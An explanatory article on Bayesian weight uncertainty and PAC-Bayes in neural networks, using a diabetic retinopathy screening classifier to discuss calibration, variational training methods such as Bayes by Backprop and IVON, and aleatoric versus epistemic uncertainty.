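# PAC-Bayesian bounds and Bayesian weight uncertainty in neural networks: when can a prediction be trusted?

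## Three questions about trusting a classifier, and the terms they need

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. Training normally gives each weight a single value. Bayesian deep learning and PAC-Bayes theory (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") instead use a probability distribution over many settings of the weights. In Bayesian deep learning, the distribution represents uncertainty about which setting is right, and researchers average the network's predictions over it in the hope of getting probabilities that match how often those predictions are correct. PAC-Bayes theory uses the distribution in a theorem that puts an upper limit on how often the network is wrong. Because the two share much of their mathematics, it is easy to credit one with what only the other provides. This confusion can do harm when someone acts on a single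 output, as a doctor does.

ARDA, an automated system from Google and Verily, is one such classifier. It checks photographs of the back of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage that can cause blindness, and has screened more than 600,000 patients in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) compared ARDA with the consensus of three ophthalmologists on photographs from 4,537 patients. ARDA caught 97.0% of cases of severe and proliferative retinopathy, the two worst grades, and correctly ruled out these grades in 96.4% of the other patients. The study excluded photographs on which the three doctors could not agree, which probably raises the figures a little, since disputed images tend to be harder.

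Only 3.7% of the gradable photographs showed disease that severe. So among 1,000 such patients, about 37 have it, and ARDA flags 36 of them. It also flags about 35 of the 963 who do not have it. It therefore makes about 36 mistakes per 1,000 patients, an error rate of 3.6%. Yet about half of its flags are wrong (Brant and colleagues put the share of correct ones at 50.7%). When ARDA raises no flag, it is wrong about one time in a thousand.

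"Can I trust it?" therefore combines three questions. A health ministry deciding whether to buy the system wants to know how often it is wrong overall. A doctor who reads "90% likely to be severe" wants to know whether the stated probabilities match frequencies, so that nine in ten such patients have severe disease. The patient wants to know whether this particular reading is likely to be wrong, and the 3.6% is little help with that.

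PAC-Bayes theory proves bounds on the overall error rate. Researchers hope, mostly on the basis of experiments, that weight uncertainty will improve the stated probabilities and identify doubtful cases. Henning (2026) observes in *An Introduction to Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that a prediction is not yet a decision, and a system that can identify doubtful cases can pass them to a person. ARDA already does this in a simple form. It marked about a fifth of the photographs as ungradable, and the screening programme refers those patients to a clinic.

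### What the network computes and what training rewards

Hasan, Nayeem and Alghamdi (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware AI-Assisted Diabetic Retinopathy Grading from Fundus Images with Ordinal Conformal Prediction*, trained networks that give each photograph five probabilities, one for each grade from no disease to proliferative disease. A network combines the pixel values with its weights, layer after layer, to produce one raw score per grade. These scores, called logits, can be positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score, then dividing each result by the total. With three grades and scores of 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network predicts the grade with the largest probability, and researchers call that probability, here 0.67, the network's confidence.

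A clinic needs a yes or no, so someone has to apply a threshold to the classifier's probabilities. The same probabilities can lead to different referrals under different thresholds. The screening pipeline in *Beyond the Model* chooses its threshold on held-out images. Its high-safety setting aims to catch at least 95% of cases, while another setting aims for 90%, accepting a few more misses in exchange for fewer needless referrals.

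Training a network requires a loss, which measures how badly the network is doing. The most natural loss is the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. Its average over all the cases that the source of the data could produce is the error rate, or risk. The 0-1 loss is a poor guide for training because a tiny change to a weight usually flips no labels and so leaves the loss unchanged. Engineers instead use the negative log-likelihood (NLL, or cross-entropy), which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. The NLL responds to every small adjustment and penalizes confident mistakes heavily. It is 0.11 if the correct label got a probability of 0.9, and 4.6 if it got 0.01.

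A large network can memorise its training photographs, reaching a training error of zero, and still misread new ones. Its true error rate is its error rate on new photographs. One can estimate this rate by counting mistakes on labelled cases held back from training, or try to prove a limit on it, as PAC-Bayes does. Both approaches assume that cases are "independent and identically distributed" (i.i.d.), meaning that every case, old or new, comes from the same fixed source and no case influences another. Two photographs of the same patient's eyes would break independence (Brant and colleagues took one photograph per patient). A new clinic with a different camera or sicker patients would break the assumption of identical distribution. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026) warn in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* that most methods for quantifying uncertainty are calibrated only under the i.i.d.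 assumption, so the uncertainty they report may not rise when the data change.

### Prior, posterior and the distance between them

To put a distribution over weights, one starts with a prior P, a distribution fixed before seeing the data. A common choice treats every weight as a small random number around zero. Bayes' rule then reweights each setting w of the weights by how well it predicted the training labels:

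posterior(w) ∝ P(w) × e^(−total NLL of w on the training data)

Suppose there were only two candidate settings of the weights, equally plausible beforehand, and one gave the observed labels three times the probability that the other did. The posterior would then be 75% to 25%. Real networks have millions of weights or more, and nobody can compute the exact posterior over all their settings. In practice, training produces a more manageable distribution Q, which variational training fits to be close to the exact posterior. PAC-Bayes also uses a P and a Q, but nobody has to believe the prior P, only to choose it without looking at the data used in the bound.

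Both approaches need to measure how far Q has moved from P, and both use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For an outcome drawn from the first distribution, take the logarithm of its probability under the first divided by its probability under the second, and average over many such draws:

KL(Q||P) = average over w from Q of log( Q(w) / P(w) )

With natural logarithms, the KL divergence is measured in nats. It is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. It is not an ordinary distance, because the order matters. The divergence from a coin that lands heads 90% of the time to a fair coin is 0.37 nats, and from the fair coin to the biased one it is 0.51. KL(Q||P) is the average surprise, beyond what is unavoidable, of someone who expects P when outcomes follow Q. A network whose weights had to move far from the prior to fit the data has a large KL divergence, which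 both Bayesian training and the PAC-Bayes bound penalize.

### Calibration, and how to measure it

A classifier is calibrated if, among all the cases to which it gives a confidence of 80%, it gets 80% right, and likewise for every other level of confidence. No finite set of cases can settle this for every level separately. The usual practice is to sort the cases into bins by confidence, compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers, and average the gaps, giving each bin a weight in proportion to its size. The result is the expected calibration error:

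ECE = sum over bins of (cases in bin / all cases) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Suppose a network classifies 200 patients. It assigns a confidence of 0.9 to 100 of its predictions and is correct for 80 of them. It assigns 0.6 to the other 100 and is correct for 60. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.10 in the first bin and zero in the second. The expected calibration error (ECE) weights each gap by the bin's share of the patients, so it is ½ × 0.10 + ½ × 0 = 0.05. The ECE alone does not show that all of the miscalibration is in the high-confidence predictions, which people are least inclined to check. Some papers therefore also report the maximum calibration error, the gap in the worst bin, which is 0.10 here.

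If a network is overconfident on half the cases in a bin and underconfident on the rest, the errors cancel out in the ECE. Kumar and colleagues showed that binning tends to make the ECE understate true miscalibration, which is why *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) also reports a second score. Researchers also draw the bins differently, some with equal widths and some with equal numbers of cases, so small differences in ECE between papers mean little.

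Calibration has a deeper limitation, which is that a classifier can achieve it without distinguishing one patient from another. Imagine a program that ignores the photograph and assigns every patient in the Tamil Nadu sample a 3.7% probability of severe or proliferative disease. Because 3.7% of those patients have it, the program is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero. If it clears everybody, its error rate is also 3.7%, practically the same as ARDA's 3.6%, but it misses every case. So a classifier can do well on both overall error and calibration and still be worthless for deciding about an individual patient.

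The NLL can differ between programs that are equally well calibrated. The program that always states the base rate has an average NLL of about 0.16 on these patients, while one that stated 51% for those whom ARDA flags and 0.1% for the rest would score about 0.06. The NLL also penalises miscalibration. In a two-class problem, stating 0.9 for cases that turn out right 80% of the time gives an average NLL of 0.545 nats, while stating 0.8 gives 0.500. The difference of roughly 0.04 is exactly the KL divergence between the true frequency and the stated one. The NLL is therefore a proper scoring rule, meaning that only the true probabilities achieve the best score on average. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) explains that accuracy is not a proper scoring rule because it depends only on which class gets the highest probability.

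### Why softmax confidence can mislead

Training minimises a loss that rewards true probabilities, so softmax outputs are, in a sense, trustworthy on the training data, but not necessarily on new cases. The network usually learns to label nearly all of its training cases correctly, and from then on the easiest way to lower the NLL is to become more certain about them. Doubling the scores 2, 1 and 0 from the earlier example to 4, 2 and 0 leaves the predicted grade unchanged but raises the confidence from 0.67 to 0.87. This lowers the loss on training cases the network labels correctly, but makes it overconfident on new cases, some of which it will get wrong.

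*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) brought the problem to wide attention. It compared LeNet, a five-layer design from the 1990s, with a 110-layer residual network on CIFAR-100, a collection of small colour photographs in 100 classes. LeNet's average confidence was close to its accuracy. The deeper network was more accurate, but its confidence was far too high, with an ECE of 16.5%. Guo and colleagues also observed how this happens in a similar network: late in training, its predicted labels improved, with test error falling from 29% to 27%, while its probabilities got worse, as measured by NLL on the test images. Greater depth, greater width and weaker regularisation (less pressure to keep the weights small) were all associated with worse calibration, though Guo and colleagues did not claim to have shown that they caused it.

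Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides all the raw scores by a single number T before the softmax, with T chosen to minimise the NLL on held-back labelled cases. A T above 1 softens the probabilities and a T below 1 sharpens them, but the predicted label doesn't change, so accuracy stays the same. For the 110-layer network, temperature scaling reduced the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%.

The often-repeated finding that modern networks are overconfident is out of date as a general statement. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues found that the newest image classifiers of their time were among the best calibrated. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) then found that a later generation was underconfident on ImageNet, the standard collection of web photographs. ConvNeXt, for example, was underconfident at 86.2% accuracy,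 with an ECE of 0.094 that temperature scaling cut to 0.016. They did not isolate the cause. The pattern did not carry over to four medical image collections, where convolutional designs, including ConvNeXt, were better calibrated than transformers, and recalibration helped less on three of the four.

Overconfidence also persists in retinal imaging. *RetiWave-Mamba* (2026), which describes a classifier for cross-sectional scans of the retina, reports an average confidence of 99.37% and an accuracy of 98.38%. The ECE of 1.18% is negligible for many purposes, but the network made 1.62 mistakes per 100 scans, about two and a half times the 0.63 implied by its confidence. When confidence is near 100%, a small gap between confidence and accuracy can mean that far more patients are misread than expected. Recalibration does not make all networks equally well calibrated. *Uncertainty of Vision Medical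 Foundation Models* (Huang and Razavian, 2026) compared seven pre-trained networks on retinal, tissue and chest images, and those that were worse calibrated at the start generally remained so after temperature scaling.

Even a well-chosen temperature does little to show whether a single prediction can be trusted. With two classes, dividing the scores by T changes the confidences but not the order of the cases, so the most doubtful photograph stays the most doubtful, even if that ranking is wrong. Softmax also divides 100% among the available grades, whether the input is a clear photograph, a smear of light or a picture of a dog. The output comes from only one setting of the weights. Another setting that fits the training photographs just as well might grade the smear quite differently, and the first network's output would not show that disagreement.

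## Learning a distribution over weights by variational inference

To take account of disagreement between settings of the weights, one can average the predictions of all of them, each in proportion to its posterior probability. The difficulty is computing that posterior. In full, Bayes' rule is

posterior(w) = P(w) × likelihood(w) / evidence

The likelihood, e^(−total NLL), is the probability that the setting w gives to all the training labels. It is easy to compute for any one w by running the network over the training data. The evidence is the average likelihood of settings drawn from the prior, and dividing by it makes the posterior probabilities add up to 1. In a network with 2.4 million weights, trying just ten values of each weight would mean 10^2,400,000 combinations. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (Arbel, Pitas and colleagues, 2023) explains that there is usually no formula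 that avoids this enumeration. Drawing a manageable number of settings from the prior does not help much either, because almost all of them predict about as well as chance. The rare settings that fit the data account for nearly all of the average, but they practically never turn up in the sample.

Variational inference approximates the exact posterior over the weights by searching a chosen family of simple distributions, such as Gaussians, for the closest member, Q.

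### Deriving the ELBO

"Closest" means having the smallest KL(Q||posterior). At first sight this is no easier, since the formula contains the posterior that nobody can compute:

KL(Q||posterior) = average over w from Q of [ log Q(w) − log posterior(w) ]

Bayes' rule lets us replace log posterior(w) with log P(w) + log likelihood(w) − log evidence. The evidence is the same number for every w, so it comes out of the average. Grouping log Q(w) with log P(w) then gives

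KL(Q||posterior) = KL(Q||P) − average over w from Q of log likelihood(w) + log evidence

Changing Q does not change the evidence, so the search can ignore it. Everything else on the right-hand side can be estimated by drawing weights from Q. With the sign reversed, this computable part is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO:

ELBO = average over w from Q of log likelihood(w) − KL(Q||P)

The log evidence equals the ELBO plus KL(Q||posterior). A KL divergence is never negative, so the ELBO is a lower bound on the log evidence, hence the name "evidence lower bound". The log evidence doesn't depend on Q, so changing Q to raise the ELBO by 0.1 nats lowers KL(Q||posterior) by exactly 0.1 nats.

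The earlier example with two candidate settings illustrates this. Suppose the better setting gives the training labels a probability of 0.3 and the other gives them 0.1. With equal prior weights, the evidence is 0.2 and its logarithm is −1.61. A Q that puts all its probability on the better setting has an ELBO of −1.90. Splitting the probability evenly gives −1.75, and the exact posterior, 75% to 25%, gives the maximum, −1.61. The Q concentrated on the better setting has the lowest ELBO of the three because the KL term penalises certainty that the data do not justify.

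The evidence is unknown for a real network, so the ELBO can show which of two distributions is closer to the exact posterior, but not how close either is, and the remaining gap can be large.

### Independent weights and the cost of precision

A Gaussian distribution over 2.4 million weights needs about 2.9 trillion numbers to describe how every pair of weights varies together. Most methods therefore make the mean-field assumption, that the weights are independent under Q. Q then needs only two numbers per weight, the mean and standard deviation of that weight's own Gaussian.

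A mean-field Q treats the weights as independent, so it cannot represent some distributions that the data may support. Suppose a signal passes through two weights in succession, so only their product matters, and the product should be 1. The pairs (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2) fit equally well, and the exact posterior can cover both. A mean-field Q that allowed both values for each weight would also produce (2, 2), whose product is 4. To avoid such poor fits, Q has to stay narrow around one good pair, so it understates how many settings fit the data.

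For a single weight with a standard normal prior (mean 0, standard deviation 1), the KL term has a simple formula. If Q gives the weight mean m and standard deviation s, then

KL = ½ (s² + m² − 1 − ln s²)

With a mean of 0.5, the KL term is about 1.93 nats for a standard deviation of 0.1 and 0.87 for one of 0.3. The narrower distribution therefore adds 1.06 nats, which is worthwhile only if it raises the average log-likelihood of the training labels by more than 1.06, making them nearly three times as probable. A weight that does not help the predictions can return to its prior, which reduces its KL term to zero. An exact value, with a standard deviation of zero, would make the KL term infinite. The log-likelihood sums over all training cases while the KL term appears only once, so more data generally justify more precision.

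Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp proposed this trade-off in 1993 as a way to keep networks simple. They treated learning as sending the labels in the shortest possible message. The message has to include the weights, and weights specified less precisely take fewer bits. The two penalties above are equal to 2.8 and 1.3 bits. In 2011 Alex Graves developed the idea into a gradient-based method for training networks in minibatches, the small random subsets of the data normally used for each update.

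### Bayes by Backprop, step by step

The best-known version is Bayes by Backprop, which Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015), in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, built on Graves's work. Its central problem is how to adjust a distribution when the loss depends on random draws from it. The solution, the reparameterisation trick, is to draw the randomness separately and then compute the weight from it with an ordinary formula, so that calculus applies. Each weight has a mean μ and a number ρ that sets its standard deviation, log(1 + e^ρ). This expression is positive for any ρ. One update goes as follows:

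1. Draw a noise value ε for each weight from a standard normal distribution.
2. Set w = μ + log(1 + e^ρ) × ε.
3. Run the network with these weights and compute the loss f = log Q(w) − log P(w) + NLL. Averaged over draws, and over the whole training set, f is minus the ELBO.
4. Use backpropagation, the standard procedure for finding how a loss responds to each weight, to get the gradient ∂f/∂w. The gradient for μ is ∂f/∂w + ∂f/∂μ. The gradient for ρ is ∂f/∂w × ε / (1 + e^(−ρ)) + ∂f/∂ρ.
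5. Subtract a small multiple of each gradient from μ and ρ, and start again with fresh noise.

Suppose a weight has μ = 0.5 and ρ = −2.25, which makes its standard deviation 0.10. Noise of 1.2 gives w = 0.62. If the NLL rises with w at that point, the gradient and the noise are both positive, so their product is positive and the NLL term lowers ρ. Noise of −1.2 gives w = 0.38. If the NLL falls as w increases at that point, the gradient and the noise are both negative, so their product is again positive and ρ is lowered again. The standard deviation of a weight at the bottom of a steep valley in the loss therefore shrinks until the KL term balances the effect of the data. Where the loss is flat, the data have no such effect, and the KL term widens the distribution towards the prior.

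The method stores twice as many numbers as an ordinary network, 4.8 million for a network with 2.4 million weights. Each draw of the noise yields a new network, so the method can generate any number of them.

Blundell and colleagues estimated the KL term from the same random draws as the NLL. This worked as well as an exact formula where one existed, and it also allowed priors for which the KL term has no exact formula. They used one such prior, a scale mixture of two Gaussians centred on zero, one wide and one very narrow, with standard deviations chosen from ranges of about 0.14 to 1 and 0.0003 to 0.0025. Under this prior, most weights are practically zero and a few are large. Adjusting the prior during training made results worse, because the prior soon adapted to the poor initial weights and then kept the weights near those values.

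Training on minibatches requires dividing the KL penalty among them, because the ELBO includes only one penalty for the whole training set. With 50,000 images in minibatches of 128, each pass through the data has 391 updates, so applying the full penalty at every update would count it 391 times. Graves gave each minibatch an equal share. Blundell and colleagues found that an uneven split worked well, with about half the penalty in the first minibatch, a quarter in the next, and so on. After ten minibatches practically none is left, so the remaining updates depend almost entirely on the data.

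"Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks" tested Bayes by Backprop on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits, with 10,000 images reserved for the final test. It mainly compared the method with dropout, which switches off random units during training to prevent memorisation. With two hidden layers of 1,200 units, the error rate was 1.32% for Bayes by Backprop, 1.36% for dropout and 1.88% for training with neither. The difference between the first two is only four images, too small to show which method is better, and at 800 units dropout made one fewer error. The choice of prior had a much larger effect. With a plain Gaussian prior, the error rate of Bayes by Backprop at 1,200 units rose to 2.04%, worse than with no regularisation. Each training update took about twice as long with Bayes by Backprop as with dropout.

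The MNIST test measured errors but not calibration. To assess uncertainty, the paper relied partly on a small curve-fitting problem, in which the Bayesian network's intervals widened where there were no data, while an ordinary network gave confident predictions along one arbitrary curve. The learned standard deviations also helped identify weights that had little effect on accuracy. When Blundell and colleagues set to zero the 95% of weights whose means were smallest relative to their standard deviations, the test error of a fully trained network rose only from 1.24% to 1.29%.

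### Why other methods became more popular

Bayes by Backprop does not scale well. Valdenegro-Toro warns that with large models the loss can grow without limit. This is partly because all the examples in a minibatch normally share one draw of the weights, so an unlucky draw distorts the whole update. Flipout randomly flips the signs of the noise for each example so that the distortions partly cancel out, but training large Bayesian networks can still fail.

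Many researchers turned to methods that leave ordinary training largely intact. The Laplace approximation trains a single network to a peak of the posterior and then fits a Gaussian around it, narrow in directions where the posterior falls off steeply and wide where it is flat. Monte Carlo dropout keeps dropout on after training, so each run of the network gives a slightly different output. It treats these outputs as draws from an approximate posterior.

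Hamiltonian Monte Carlo uses the slope of the posterior to move through the space of weights and reach distant but plausible settings. Its samples approach the exact posterior if it runs long enough, but this takes too much computation for most large networks. Deep ensembles, the usual alternative to all these methods, average the outputs of several networks trained separately from different random starts. They don't require a prior or a KL term, but they take several times the computation of a single network.

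### IVON: variational training at the cost of Adam

Improved Variational Online Newton (IVON) goes back to optimising the ELBO directly. In *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*, Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024) designed it to resemble Adam, an optimiser commonly used for large models. Adam keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient, and uses them to set that weight's step size. IVON replaces the squared gradient with an estimate of curvature, meaning how sharply the loss bends as the weight changes. This estimate determines both the step size and the weight's uncertainty.

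At each update IVON draws weights θ from a Gaussian with mean m and standard deviation σ, and computes the gradient g on a minibatch. It then estimates the curvature as

ĥ = g × (θ − m) / σ²

This is the same product of gradient and noise that made weights more precise in Bayes by Backprop. In a valley, the gradient tends to be positive to the right of the mean and negative to the left, so the product is positive on average, and more so the steeper the valley. A single estimate is very noisy and can even be negative. IVON therefore keeps a running average h, with a correction that guarantees it stays positive. It moves the mean by a step proportional to the averaged gradient divided by h + δ, and sets

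σ = 1 / √(λ (h + δ))

Here λ is normally the number of training examples, and δ is a small constant that plays the role of the prior. With 50,000 examples, a weight gets a standard deviation of 0.045 if h + δ is 0.01, and 0.0045 if h + δ is 1. If the loss does not depend on a weight, h is zero and σ equals the prior's width. An earlier method related to IVON estimated curvature by squaring the gradient of each example separately, which doubled the computation needed for training. IVON needs only the ordinary minibatch gradient and one extra multiplication.

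Shen and colleagues used IVON to train a 773-million-weight version of the language model GPT-2 from scratch. Its perplexity on held-back text, which is e raised to the average NLL per word or word fragment, was 12.6, compared with 13.0 when trained with AdamW, a common variant of Adam. The model is small by current standards but far larger than the MNIST networks of 2015. They also trained image classifiers on ImageNet and CIFAR-100, and compared IVON with AdamW and with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), a simpler optimiser that often does better on images.

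| Method | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet ECE | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 75.2% | 0.066 | 64.1% | 0.278 |
| SGD | 76.6% | 0.038 | 74.5% | 0.113 |
| IVON, mean weights only | 77.3% | 0.035 | 74.5% | 0.152 |
| IVON, average of 64 networks | 77.5% | 0.022 | 75.1% | 0.021 |

AdamW probably overfitted on CIFAR-100, so SGD is the fairer comparison there. IVON's better calibration on CIFAR-100 came from averaging over 64 draws of the weights, which brought the ECE down to 0.021. Its mean weights alone were worse calibrated than the SGD network. Shen and colleagues are right that training with IVON takes about as much compute as with Adam, but a prediction that averages 64 networks takes 64 times as much compute as an ordinary one. Averaging fewer draws gives part of the benefit.

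The comparison on CIFAR-10, an easier dataset with ten classes, could also include Bayes by Backprop. It reached 91.1% accuracy with an ECE of 0.053, worse on both counts than plain SGD (91.9% and 0.040). IVON reached 92.7% and 0.008. Monte Carlo dropout matched IVON's ECE, with 91.9% accuracy. An ensemble of five SGD networks was more accurate than either, at 93.6%, but had a slightly higher ECE of 0.014. Combining five IVON runs raised accuracy to 94.4% and ECE to 0.029.

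IVON works poorly with batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales signals inside a network using statistics of the current minibatch. It is also still limited by the mean-field assumption. Researchers use it nevertheless. *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization* (2026), for example, uses it to study epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty about which model is right.

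### Singular Bayesian neural networks: weights that vary together

Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks*, relax the independence assumption while storing fewer numbers than mean-field does. The weights between two layers form a table, or matrix, W with m rows and n columns. Instead of learning a distribution for each entry, they write the matrix as a product

W = A Bᵀ

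where A has m rows, B has n rows, and both have only r columns. They then learn an independent Gaussian for each entry of A and B, using the sampling method and the scale-mixture prior of Bayes by Backprop. One of their language networks has layers of 256 by 512 weights and uses r = 16. Mean-field needs 262,144 numbers for such a layer, counting means and standard deviations, and the two factors need 24,576.

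The weights are dependent even though the entries of A and B are drawn independently. With r = 1, each weight is one entry of A times one entry of B. If a draw makes an entry of A 10% larger, every weight in the corresponding row grows by 10%. A larger r allows more complicated patterns of dependence. Factoring W this way limits it to rank r or less, meaning that all its rows are combinations of r basic rows.

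Such matrices take up no volume in the space of all matrices, just as a sheet of paper with zero thickness takes up no volume in a room. Q is called "singular" because it places all its probability on a set with zero volume. The KL divergence of Q from an ordinary Gaussian prior over the whole matrix would be infinite, so Toure and Stephens place the prior on A and B and compute the KL there.

How much the restriction harms predictions depends on how well a low-rank matrix can approximate the weights the task needs. Toure and Stephens prove that the extra loss is small when the discarded part of the matrix is small. The discarded part was not always negligible in experiments. For a network that predicts deaths in intensive care, r = 15 preserved only about three quarters of the sum of the squared weights in a conventionally trained network.

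In that experiment, on records from 4,490 test stays, the low-rank network ranked patients by risk as well as full mean-field did. In 89.5% of random pairs of one patient who died and one who survived, it gave the higher score to the patient who died, compared with 92.9% for an ensemble of five ordinary networks. Its probabilities were worse, with an NLL of 0.433 against 0.401 for mean-field and 0.300 for the ensemble. Since 8.6% of test patients died, predicting an 8.6% risk for everyone would score about 0.293. All three methods did worse than this, probably because the experiment gave each death almost twelve times the weight of a survival, which inflates the predicted risks. The low-rank network was best at recognising unfamiliar cases, which were newborns in a test of networks trained on adults.

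The low-rank method did better against mean-field when classifying film reviews as positive or negative. It was right 80.6% of the time with 1.5 million parameters, compared with 75.2% for mean-field with 19.8 million and 82.5% for the ensemble with 49.6 million. Training took 8 minutes for the low-rank network, 23 for mean-field and 65 for the ensemble. In a third experiment, the networks forecast air pollution in Beijing. Intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so 79% of the time for both Bayesian networks and only 31% for the ensemble.

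Toure and Stephens also multiplied the KL term by a factor that they tuned for each task on validation data. With a factor other than 1, the objective is no longer the ELBO, and Q no longer approximates the exact posterior for the stated prior and likelihood. They say they tuned the factor because a strong penalty limits accuracy, while a weak one lets the distribution shrink until it expresses hardly any uncertainty.

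Correlated weights alone did not produce good calibration. A single low-rank network had an ECE of 0.166 on the film reviews. In a supplementary experiment, run only once, averaging five separately trained low-rank networks cut the ECE to 0.054. It also lowered the NLL from 0.523 to 0.415, slightly below the ordinary ensemble's 0.434. The five networks together stored only about 7 million numbers.

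## From uncertain weights to an uncertain prediction

Once training has produced a distribution Q over weights, the doctor still needs a single answer for each patient. Model averaging draws S settings of the weights from Q, runs each of the resulting networks on the same input x, and averages the probabilities they give to each label y:

p(y|x) ≈ (1/S) × [ p(y|x, w₁) + … + p(y|x, w_S) ]

Suppose three networks assign probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 that a photograph shows severe disease, for an average of 0.6. If the patient does have severe disease, the networks' NLLs are 0.11, 0.51 and 1.20, with a mean of 0.61, while the averaged prediction has an NLL of 0.51. The averaged prediction can be worse than the best network, but its NLL is never higher than the networks' mean NLL. It is also never more confident than the networks are on average. Averaging therefore helps to correct overconfidence,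 but it can also make predictions underconfident, which may be why combining five IVON runs on CIFAR-10 raised the ECE as well as the accuracy.

The average would also be 0.6 if all three networks gave 0.6, so we have to look at their individual predictions to see whether they agree.

### Splitting the uncertainty in two

The usual measure of doubt in a set of probabilities is entropy:

H = −sum over labels of p × log₂ p

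Entropy is zero when one label has all the probability and largest when every label is equally likely. The maximum is 1 bit for two labels and 2.3 bits for the five grades of retinopathy. The predictive entropy is the entropy of the averaged probabilities. The expected entropy is the average of the networks' own entropies. It is never larger than the predictive entropy, and the gap between them is the mutual information:

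mutual information = predictive entropy − expected entropy

Two photographs can both have an averaged probability of 0.5 for a yes-or-no diagnosis, and therefore a predictive entropy of 1 bit. For one photograph, every network gives 0.5. Each prediction has an entropy of 1 bit, so the expected entropy is 1 bit and the mutual information is zero. For the other photograph, half the networks give 0.99 and half give 0.01. Each prediction is nearly certain, with an entropy of only 0.08 bits, so the mutual information is 0.92 bits.

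Researchers commonly read the expected entropy as aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise in the data, and the mutual information as epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing which model is right. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes this split as standard for several tasks, including choosing which predictions to withhold. The split could also help a clinic decide what to do next. *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (De Jong, Sburlea and colleagues, 2024) contrasts an object that is clearly visible but unfamiliar to the model with one hidden from view. A person may recognise the unfamiliar object, but the hidden one requires a new picture.

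What counts as noise depends partly on the model. Haußmann and colleagues give the example of a die roll, which is random under a model that ignores the details of the throw but predictable, in principle, under one that includes them.

### Conflict is not the same as ignorance

Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, accept the mathematics of the split but dispute this reading of it. Suppose that, before any data are collected, the networks' probabilities of disease are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The predictive entropy is again 1 bit, but the mutual information is only 0.28 bits and the expected entropy is 0.72. The split thus attributes most of the doubt to noise in the data, even though there are no data yet. Mutual information reaches its maximum of 1 bit when half the networks are certain of disease and half are certain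 of health. That state is more informed than the even spread, because it rules out every probability between 0 and 1. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses rather than ignorance.

They also object that mutual information depends on where the networks' probabilities lie, even when the gap between them is the same. Two networks that give 0.4 and 0.6 have a mutual information of 0.03 bits, while two that give 0.8 and 1.0 have 0.11. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) uses variances instead. For each label, the aleatoric part is the average of p(1 − p) over the networks, and the epistemic part is the variance of p. Both pairs of networks then have the same epistemic uncertainty, 0.01. But variance does not solve the problem of ignorance, because the even spread still gets a lower score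 (0.08) than the split between 0.99 and 0.01 (0.24).

Treating total uncertainty as the sum of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty causes another difficulty. Before training, total and epistemic uncertainty should both be at their maximum, which is 1 bit when there are two labels. This leaves nothing for aleatoric uncertainty, however noisy the data are. Wimmer (2025), in *Representing and Quantifying Predictive Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, points out that the problem is most severe when data are scarce, which is when a model is likely to make its largest errors.

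Wimmer and colleagues tested the measures with ensembles of ten networks and with the Laplace approximation, on MNIST and CIFAR-10. In three of the four combinations, the aleatoric estimate fell as the training set grew, although the images were just as noisy. When they shrank the images to 3 by 3 pixels, the ensembles' accuracy fell sharply but their epistemic estimates stayed very low. The low estimates may be partly right, since a nine-pixel image is ambiguous to any model.

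### Do the two estimates measure different things?

If the split works, the images with the highest aleatoric estimates should not always be those with the highest epistemic estimates. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, checked this on ImageNet for twelve methods that produce a distribution over predictions. The rank correlation between the two estimates, which is 1 when both put the images in the same order, was between 0.78 and 0.99 for every method. Some correlation is unavoidable because ImageNet has relatively few ambiguous images to learn from, but Mucsányi and colleagues estimate that this accounts for at most 0.45.

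De Jong and colleagues reply that correlation is the wrong test, because good estimates of the two uncertainties have to be correlated if the noisy images really are also the unfamiliar ones. They instead changed one kind of uncertainty at a time, by retraining networks on between 1% and 100% of the data or by randomly swapping labels. With deep ensembles, mutual information, the epistemic estimate, fell as the data increased, as it should, and swapping labels affected it only slightly. Expected entropy, the aleatoric estimate, should not depend on the amount of data, but it rose with the size of the dataset. Wimmer and colleagues had found that it fell. The results probably differ because de Jong and colleagues trained for more passes on the smaller datasets, which makes networks more confident. An ensemble trained from scratch on ImageNet also gave a sound epistemic estimate and an unsound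 aleatoric one.

The results also depend on how the networks are trained. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) reports an absolute correlation of 0.985 between the epistemic estimate and true aleatoric uncertainty for a pretrained network, compared with 0.312 for one trained from scratch. This is a concern for medical imaging, where developers often start from pretrained networks. Implementation may matter too. *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2022) found that Flipout produced no epistemic uncertainty, yet de Jong and colleagues, who include Valdenegro-Toro, rank it among the best methods.

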